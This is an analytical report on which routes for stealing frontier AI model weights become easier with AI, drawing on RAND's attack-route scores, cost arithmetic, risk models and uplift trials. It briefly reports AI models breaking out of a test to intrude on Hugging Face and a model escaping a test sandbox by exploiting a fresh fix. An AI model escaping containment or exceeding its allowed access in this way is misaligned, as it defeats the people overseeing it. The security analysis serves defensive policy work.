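# Which ways of stealing AI model weights get easier with AI, and which do not

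## Model weights, the attackers and the known routes

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them, usually over weeks or months, until the model's outputs fit the training data. The result is a set of very large files, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models, called frontier models, on servers they control. They sell access over the internet, so customers can send requests and receive answers without getting the weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them.

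Stealing model weights means taking a copy of the weight files from the developer. People can try it with a deceptive email, a flaw in server software, a bribe or, in the extreme case, soldiers. Security reports call these methods attack vectors; this report calls them routes. AI systems can now do part of the skilled work that some routes require, such as writing the email or finding the flaw, but they cannot supply soldiers. AI therefore helps a thief much more on some routes than on others, and a developer deciding what to defend first needs to know which routes are getting easier.

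### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The weights are the product of that computing, the training data and any unpublished methods the engineers used. Someone who steals only the source code or the data still has to pay for the training.

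Weights also differ from most stolen data because the developer cannot switch off a copied model, whereas a bank can block a stolen card number and a company can reset a stolen password. The copy also lacks the controls on a hosted model, such as usage logs, filters and the power to close an account. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists the consequences for companies and countries: a rival state could erase what may be years of technological lead, and a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. A stolen model becomes outdated as its developer trains better ones, so a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again.

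RAND listed only two things that a thief with the weights would still need, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the layout software needs to fit the numbers together, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. In 2024, running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words), or under $7 per million words.

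That figure probably makes the job look easier than it is. The thief first has to own or rent the machines. Weights that run to terabytes do not fit on a single chip, so even one working copy takes a group of linked processors and engineers who know how to spread a model across them. This is routine work for a state or a large company. A small criminal gang may well prefer to steal access to a model that already runs on someone else's hardware, and in 2026 many did. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes what Google's investigators call LLMjacking, in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

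### The record of thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the companies who had received the models legitimately, rather than from break-ins.

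In October 2026, hackers twice got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. They used the company's own internal credentials the first time and came in through an outside cloud provider the second. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported Fireworks' statement that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The incomplete models were presumably partly trained weights, which would make this a form of weight theft, but nothing in the coverage suggests that a frontier model was involved. In July, an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI (2026) then traced the intrusion to its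 own models, which had broken out of a test. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI mentioned stolen weights.

A lack of public reports of weight theft would be weak evidence that none had happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

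### How RAND drew up its list

Nevo and colleagues drew on published literature and interviews with 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Another four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six came from government national security work, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats, meaning thefts by people with legitimate access.

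For each candidate route, the researchers looked for a real attack on any kind of digital system in which the route had worked. When they found none, they still kept the route if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that real cases existed but were not public. The final list has 38 routes in nine categories. The vast majority have a real precedent, mostly in attacks on targets other than AI developers.

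A route here means any way of getting closer to the weights, even if it does not complete the theft. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has used one route and will probably need others to steal the weights.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, meaning the resources a single operation can use. The classes run from OC1 to OC5, and each has everything available to the classes below it.

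| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No prepared infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, much less money and skill but access to sensitive systems |
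| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the strongest institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

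The same country can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. For scale, RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

OC3 is the odd category because it puts together a ransomware gang and a disgruntled researcher, who have little in common. Nevo and colleagues group them because guarding against either takes a similar level of investment. The grouping is awkward for judging how much AI helps, because the gang lacks access and the researcher lacks hacking skill, and AI can make up only for the missing skill.

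### What the scores mean

RAND scored the feasibility of each of the 38 routes from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that one operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success at that step. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives the scores for one route from each category.

| Category (number of routes) | An example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
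|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacking software whose owner has not installed a published fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Using a coding error in the software that checks permissions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a second, less protected copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
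| AI-specific routes (5) | Training an imitation on the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Tapping a communication line | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Planting a rigged USB device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising a service or product that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

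The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security. A frontier developer presumably has better security, which would make the true chances lower. If a route consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the scores assume that the victim has that defence. They also account for willingness, so an attacker who could carry out the step but would find it too costly or too risky counts as failing. This matters a good deal for routes such as an armed raid. Each score describes the most capable attacker in the class.

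Even a score of 1 does not guarantee safety, because it covers only a single operation. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent.

On these numbers, an amateur with $1,000 already has roughly an even chance of succeeding by three routes: exploiting unpatched software, deceiving staff, and using exposed passwords or keys. Nine other routes score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3. (Nine is the count in Nevo and colleagues' table, though they also give the number as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another.) Most of the nine require physical force, people on site or the power of a state, as with armed break-ins, military takeover or planting a job candidate. A few are technical, such as reconstructing a model's weights by querying it, or reading side channels, which are unintended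 leaks of information through such things as power use or radio emission. We therefore can't tell from a low score for weak attackers whether AI could raise it.

### How far to trust them

The scores reflect the opinions of experts, who first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores, and finally debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore a rough midpoint of opinion rather than a true average, and a one-point gap between two routes probably means little. The researchers did overrule any expert who called a route infeasible for a class of attacker that had demonstrably used it.

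The experts agreed most about ordinary digital security, the first four categories in the table. They agreed much less about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and access to isolated networks, where fewer attackers operate and academics publish less. Their answers varied especially widely on side channels and on access to zero-days at scale, meaning a ready stock of software flaws that the vendors do not yet know about. On the AI-specific routes, they agreed mainly that nobody could be sure. They also agreed more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. The baseline for measuring what AI adds is therefore most reliable for digital attacks by amateurs and criminals.

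Nevo and colleagues thought their scores were more likely to be too low than too high. States have methods unknown to outsiders, and known methods cost them less than the market price. A working attack on the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for much less. Nevo and colleagues also assumed, when scoring states, that the attacker was a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies at home is in a worse position than the table indicates.

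The scores describe feasibility in 2024. RAND put an asterisk on seven routes whose nature could change very rapidly, but not on finding new software flaws. The seven are deceiving staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific routes.

### Five levels of protection

RAND matches a security level to each class of attacker. An SL1 system can probably stop amateur attempts, and an SL2 system should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. An SL3 system can probably withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can probably withstand most standard operations by the leading state agencies. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against such operations, and that the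 missing measures might take around five years to develop and install.

The scores help decide which defences belong at which level. Generally, a defence against a given route starts at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that route, although the researchers adjusted the results with the experts' advice. Finding and using a single zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so protection against it starts at SL2. If AI raised an amateur's chance of success above 20 percent, that protection would belong at SL1, and a developer that had built its defences to the 2024 table would be one level short on that route.

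## What decides how much AI can lower the cost of a route

How much AI helps with a route depends on how much of the route is work that AI can do. Finding a new software flaw is nearly all skilled work, so AI that does this work well could plausibly get an amateur past that 20 percent line. It could not do the same for an armed break-in. Most of RAND's 38 routes fall between these two.

The rest are gating requirements, which an attacker must have and AI cannot supply. A bribe takes money and an employee willing to accept it. A wiretap may take a government that can order a telephone company to cooperate. The distinction is not exact, since a gang could use AI to steal the money for a bribe, but it would still have to find someone who would take it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement in an attacker's success, speed or cost from using AI. A route's exposure is how much its cost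 or success changes with uplift.

### The arithmetic of cost

Suppose that skilled work of the kind AI can do makes up a share *p* of a route's cost, and that AI makes this work *s* times cheaper. Everything else costs the same as before. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

If AI divides the cost of skilled work by *s* = 10, a route whose cost was 80 percent skilled work now costs 0.2 + 0.08, or 28 percent of what it did. A route whose cost was 20 percent skilled work now costs 0.8 + 0.02, or 82 percent.

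Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up. Even if AI did the skilled work for free, the first route would still cost 20 percent of its old price and the second 80 percent. If AI made the skilled work a hundred times cheaper instead of ten times, the first route's cost would fall only from 28 to 20.8 percent of the old price, and the second's from 82 to 80.2 percent. Once AI is fairly good at the work, *p* matters a lot more than further progress in AI.

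AI also changes which defences raise an attacker's cost most. Without AI, doubling the skilled work on the first route would raise the cost to 180 percent of the original, while doubling everything else would raise it to only 120 percent. With AI, the cost starts at 28 percent of the original. Doubling the skilled work would raise it to 36 percent, and doubling everything else would raise it to 48 percent, because the part that AI cannot reduce now makes up 71 percent of the total.

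### What real attacks cost

Nobody has published a value of *p* for each of RAND's routes. The closest work is *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argued that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of phases that used to be slow, expensive or demanding enough to limit complex operations to well-resourced groups. They proposed to track this collapse by repeatedly measuring the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation. To choose the attacks, they reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

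To find out how much each phase of an attack costs, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts, who specialise in breaking into systems, what it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. These included Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The experts estimated the days of labour and direct expenses for each phase, assuming that a median Google specialist would do the work without AI. A second expert either made a separate estimate or reviewed the first. The researchers then priced the labour at a salary of $500,000.

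| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious code or message | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for, such as copying data | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run code or gain access | 9.8% |
| Delivery | Gets the malicious code to the target | 8.3% |
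| Command and control | Keeps a hidden channel to the compromised machines | 6.4% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% |

On these averages, an attack would cost about half as much if AI made weaponisation and reconnaissance ten times cheaper and didn't change the cost of the other phases. This estimate is rough because every phase mixes labour with expenses, and single cases shift the averages considerably. Without SolarWinds, for example, the share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6 to 11 percent. All 13 cases are cyberattacks, so the survey has no prices for bribes or break-ins.

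The choice of salary matters even more. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assumed $30,000 a year for a Russian cyber professional when they checked whether their estimates were plausible. If labour makes up 80 percent of an attack's cost at Google's salary, it makes up only about 19 percent at $30,000. A gang with low-paid staff would therefore save little money by using AI. It might still gain a great deal if it can't find enough skilled people at any wage, but the cost formula doesn't include that benefit.

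Rodriguez and colleagues also tested how well a model could do the expensive work. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges, with up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace), at 40 percent, and worst at exploiting flaws, at about 6 percent, often because it made small syntax errors or fell back on generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI then mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. These results are out of date, because they describe a model from early 2025 and models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

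### Speed, attempts and the risk of arrest

Some routes have a deadline. A published flaw is useful only until the victim installs the fix, so an attacker who needs a month to write the exploit may be too late, however little that month costs. Speed can also help after a break-in. Some experts consulted by Murray and colleagues pointed out that an intruder is at high risk of detection while trying to gain more permissions on a machine. Working faster leaves less time for someone to notice, though this helps less against automatic defences.

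When each attempt costs less, an attacker can also afford more of them. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the attacker could originally afford ten, for an overall chance of 18 percent. If AI cuts the cost per attempt to 28 percent of the original, the same budget covers 35 attempts and the overall chance rises to 51 percent. If AI cuts the cost only to 82 percent, the budget covers 12 attempts and the chance is 22 percent. The gap between these two cases could widen further if AI runs attacks without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the number of attacks may then depend on the AI's capability rather than on how many people want to attack.

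This formula works for a criminal who can try thousands of small businesses, but it works less well for the theft of frontier weights, which only a few companies have. Repeated attempts hit the same security team, which can learn from each failure and close the gap that the next attempt would have used. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the true chance of success is lower than the formula gives.

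The risk of prison also matters. A hacker working from a country that won't extradite takes little personal risk with each new attempt, while someone who carries a rigged device into a data centre risks an arrest that would usually end their attempts. AI may lower that risk a little by replacing accomplices who might talk, but it cannot replace the person in the building. Even criminals who work remotely may hold back. Some experts in the Murray study doubted that ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, would want to launch many more attacks, since this could draw attention. RAND's scores already allow for such reluctance.

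### A chain of steps, worked through

Most thefts need several steps, which makes gating requirements matter even more. For example, a lone professional (OC2) might have to find and use a zero-day, then turn that foothold into wider permissions (privilege escalation). Suppose AI gives this attacker the skilled labour of a criminal syndicate (OC3). The table converts RAND's scores to probabilities using the midpoint of each 20-point band, so a score of 2 becomes 0.3 and a 4 becomes 0.7.

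| Step | OC2 alone | OC2 with the skilled labour of OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and use a zero-day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Escalate privileges | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both steps | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| A gated step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three steps | 0.015 | 0.063 |

The gated step could be getting past a building's access controls, which RAND scores at 1 for both classes. AI makes the attacker 4.2 times as likely to succeed whether or not the route includes this step. An uplift estimate that gives only this ratio leaves out how often the attacker succeeds and how much more AI could help. Without the gated step, the attacker goes from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time, while with it, the attacker goes from one success in 67 tries to one in 16. Even if AI became perfect at both digital steps, the longer chain would succeed only 10 percent of the time.

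The example is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the midpoints of RAND's bands. Across the full bands, the chance of completing the two digital steps ranges from 0.08 to 0.24 for OC2 and from 0.48 to 0.8 for OC3, so the improvement could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

Multiplying the numbers also treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. When RAND's experts scored a step, they took into account whether the attacker could manage the steps required before it, as Nevo and colleagues explain in their definitions. Multiplying therefore counts some failures twice and makes the chain look harder than it is. Other assumptions make the chain look easier. The scores are for a victim with weaker defences than a frontier developer should have. A syndicate also has money and attack infrastructure that extra labour does not replace. And since OC3 includes insiders, the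 0.9 for privilege escalation might describe an insider who already has an account, and AI could not turn an outsider into an insider.

### Exposure is different from danger

Bribing an employee and extortion both score 4 for OC3, a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, and AI has little to do with either. Low exposure to AI only means that better AI is unlikely to make a route much more dangerous than it already is. A developer who ignored bribery because of its low exposure would be making a serious mistake.

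By contrast, attacking a coding error in the software that checks permissions is mostly skilled work, so its exposure should be high, but RAND gave it only a 2 for OC3. AI could double a syndicate's chance of success from about 0.3 to 0.6, but bribery would still be more likely to work.

Exposure also varies with the attacker. The strongest states (OC5) already score 5 on 20 of the 38 routes. On those routes, AI can save them time and staff or let them run more operations at once, but it can hardly raise their chance of success. Amateurs score 1 on 28 routes and have far more room to improve, at least on those that have no gate. Developers take a similar view in their safety policies. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, these policies concentrate on unskilled attackers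 and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled ones, who may get less immediate value from AI but could still do great harm.

The seven routes that RAND marked as likely to change fast are not necessarily the ones AI will make easier, because a route can change for reasons unrelated to attackers using AI. For instance, the software that developers use to run their models is young, and a redesign could suddenly open or close a route.

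Finding zero-days was not among the seven, even though it depends on skilled work about as much as any route on the list and takes much the same skill as finding flaws in machine-learning software, which was included. By February 2026 the AI companies had reached a different view. The Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every company treated the discovery of zero-days as a major threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a model needs further testing or stronger safeguards. Amazon's threshold concerns AI that helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their use. One of Meta's concerns AI that finds and reliably exploits critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.

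### Risk models of nine attacks

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published models explain how AI's hacking ability leads to harm. The most detailed attempt to cover a range of attackers is by Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine attacks, from an amateur's phishing emails (OC1) to a top state agency's espionage against a weapons manufacturer (OC5).

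The model of each attack multiplies four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In the model of ransomware against small companies, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year without AI. About 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the yearly damage would be about five times as large, because the increases multiply.

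Murray and colleagues split the chance of a successful attack into a chance for each step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. They asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

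Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine attacks, the ransomware case. The researchers approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight attacks, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the roles of five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

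In the ransomware case, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. The simulated estimates may therefore all be too low, and Murray and colleagues warned against using the exact figures for decisions.

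Amateur phishing showed the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Risk rose in seven of the nine models. It fell below the level without AI in the other two, which covered espionage by a top state agency and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled operators. They lowered several numbers only slightly, but because these are multiplied together, the combined effect was large.

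The espionage result is weaker evidence than it looks because, in both models where risk fell, the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. The narrower ranges left out the small chance of very large values, which lowered the average even where the experts expected little change. The result is consistent with RAND's top class of attackers having little room to improve, but it does not establish that states gain nothing from AI. Apart from phishing, the models showed no clear relationship between an attacker's class and the size of the uplift.

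The gains also didn't follow a steady pattern across the steps of an attack. Getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage gained the most overall, but in some of the models the chance of getting in fell. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that other studies disagree about which steps gain most. These findings give little support for ranking the routes only by the stage of the attack at which they occur.

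The experts' reasons are more useful than their numbers, because the experts repeatedly cite things that AI cannot supply. One human expert recalled that LockBit, a ransomware group, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from would-be partners. Others said that a gang needs a known name for its threats to be credible, and that many victims follow company policy in deciding whether to pay, however good the negotiator is. The simulated experts repeatedly wrote that AI cannot get an intruder across a network whose parts are properly isolated from each other. These are effectively gating requirements, and they exist even in ordinary digital crime.

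Murray and colleagues included only attacks on which they expected AI to have a noticeable effect, and all nine are digital. Their nine models are therefore not evidence that bribery and break-ins gain less from AI than hacking does. The case that physical and human routes have low exposure to AI must rest on what those routes require and on the separate evidence about each.

SaferAI also looked at where attacks fail, using the ransomware case with human estimates. Without AI, attackers failed more often at privilege escalation than at moving to other machines in the network. With the AI of late 2025, they failed more often at moving to other machines, because AI had helped much more with privilege escalation. Getting in was the second most common point of failure in both cases, and became relatively less important when the experts imagined an AI model that could solve every problem in both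 collections. The cost formula also shows that as AI makes one part of an attack easier, the remaining parts become the main obstacle.

The study's "current" AI is now out of date. For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55 percent of the 37 puzzles that Anthropic tried. For BountyBench, they used OpenAI's o3, which had found 12.5 percent of the flaws, and they suspected that newer models would do better. Cybench scores had been rising fast, from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Several generations of models have followed, so the study's 2025 estimates for a hypothetical AI that solves every task are probably closer to the present than its estimates for "current" AI. With such an AI, the estimated risk was higher still in most of the risk models. In the ransomware case, the gains also spread more evenly across the steps, and moving through the network became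 one of the steps that benefited.

A reader who commented on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that test scores are a poor guide to the potential impact of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026. The same reader doubted that multiplying many small estimates was better than asking experts directly how much damage they expected. If an attack became very profitable, more criminals would take it up, and victims who were losing a lot of money would improve their defences. The SaferAI researchers agreed that their risk models leave out both reactions. They replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that separate estimates show where experts disagree. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends including the links between steps in the risk model, with a diagram of how success at one step changes the chance of success at the next.

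Controlled experiments would measure uplift more directly. RAND published one with human participants in May 2026, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues. But as Murray and colleagues observed, nobody can run a realistic experiment on a major state's best hackers as they attack a real espionage target. Estimates for OC5 will probably keep relying on judgement for some time. SaferAI had not yet checked its models for any class of attacker against records of real attacks.

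## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Exploiting a software flaw depends almost entirely on skilled work, more so than any other way of stealing the weights. An attacker studies code, finds a mistake and writes a program to exploit it. Most of this happens on the attacker's own computer, where the victim can't see it, and it doesn't require an accomplice or a government's help. AI should therefore make it much easier, and several groups have now measured parts of this effect.

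The table gives RAND's 2024 scores for five routes of this kind.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published flaw whose fix the victim has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A reported flaw that the vendor has not fully fixed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A standing stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A flaw in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

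The strongest states already score 5 on every row, so amateurs and lone professionals have the most to gain from AI. An amateur with a single zero-day has less than a 20 percent chance of success, while a criminal syndicate with one has a 60 to 80 percent chance. Most of that difference comes from skill and the money to buy it.

### From suspicious code to a working exploit

Finding and exploiting a software flaw has three stages. First, a researcher reads the source code, or takes apart the finished program if the source is secret, to look for places where unexpected input could do harm. A classic example is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there.

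Much suspicious-looking code turns out to be harmless, for instance because another part of the program has already checked the input. The second stage is therefore to confirm that the flaw is real, often by making the program crash.

A crash alone is of little use to a thief, so in the third stage the researcher writes an exploit that turns the fault into control of the machine, gets past the protections of modern systems and works reliably on slightly different computers. This often takes more than one flaw. Browsers, for example, run web pages in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, so a full takeover usually needs a chain of exploits: one to run code inside the sandbox, another to get out, and perhaps a third to gain administrator rights.

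A sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to develop, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. RAND studied about 200 zero-days in 2017 and found that most of the exploits had taken less than a month to develop, as Threatpost reported in *Zero days have staying power*. Buying an exploit costs far more than a month's salary because the price also covers failed searches, secrecy and the risk that the vendor will fix the flaw. RAND gives the example of a Chrome exploit at $500,000, but some exploits sell for much more. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an anonymous and therefore weak source, says the broker Crowdfense offers up to $9 million for attacks that work without the victim clicking on anything.

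Few attackers can pay such prices. The Chrome exploit would cost 50 times the budget of a lone professional (OC2) and half the budget of a syndicate (OC3). A $9 million exploit would leave a standard state operation (OC4) with $1 million for everything else. Governments are the main customers. In her Atlantic Council study of the trade, *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) cites Google's finding that companies selling to governments were behind about half of the zero-days Google caught in use in 2023 and 2024. She found that zero-day exploitation was becoming harder and more expensive, and that middlemen drove the price up further.

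In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, making them free for anyone to use. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging computer worms on record. GovAI takes this as evidence that writing elite exploits was the main technical obstacle, since other people quickly managed the rest. Vendors could fix the particular flaws in that leak, but fixing individual flaws would not stop an AI model from finding new ones.

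### Known flaws

An attacker who uses a known flaw does not have to search for it, because the vendor has announced what is wrong and the fix shows where. Even mature cyber commands still rely mainly on known exploits, according to *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, from the US Council on Foreign Relations. RAND scored flaws that still lack a full fix lower than flaws with one, presumably because there are fewer of them at any time and an attacker has no finished fix to study.

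RAND has run two tests of how much AI helps with hacking tasks of this general kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the first, a randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use chatbots based on models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

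The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed any of the three attack chains, but the trial could only have detected a very large effect. Almost nobody finished the harder chains. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, and novices who finished did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. These gains may well be real, but if the 157 participants were split evenly by skill and access to AI, each group had only about 40 people, and chance alone can easily produce an 18-point gap between groups that small.

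The chatbots also refused at least one request from half of the people who used them, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up three or more times. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps because it gave them enough basic knowledge and motivation to carry on.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run commands. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The people in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

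The retest used newer models than the earlier study, and the models did the work themselves instead of advising a person, who can fail to carry out even good advice. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each change contributed. The retest also didn't involve novices, so the conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how simple the prompts were. In one case a model built on another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. Real intruders could benefit in the same way from an earlier break-in that the victim had not fully cleaned up.

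The retest is strong evidence that AI helps amateurs. In RAND's 2024 scores, they already had an even chance against unpatched software, but as Sperisen and colleagues point out, they depended on malicious code prepared by more skilled programmers. Now AI can write that code on demand. The entire retest cost about $20, well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur.

Speed matters just as much on this route. IAPS cites figures from a tracking site showing that the average time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because a flaw published in April 2026 can't yet have a two-year delay. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that measures the hacking abilities of AI models, gives a cleaner example from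 a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to break out of a sandbox. The model found a fix that had been added to the sandbox's public source code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fix was for, and had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared. The first official release with the fix came out four days later, so even a developer that installed every update immediately would have been exposed for most of those four days.

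Attackers also have more known flaws to choose from. Epoch AI's July 2026 article *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes a large increase in the number of serious flaws that people are disclosing and fixing. Epoch takes the increase as a sign that the most capable models have so far mainly helped defenders. Every published fix also gives attackers a new target on any system without it. But attackers never use most published flaws, so the number published is a poor measure of how many would help a thief.

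### Single zero-days

Through most of 2025, reported counts of AI-discovered flaws were in the single or double digits, according to IAPS. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, the model chained four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox and gain higher privileges on the operating system, which Anthropic said would have taken experts weeks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

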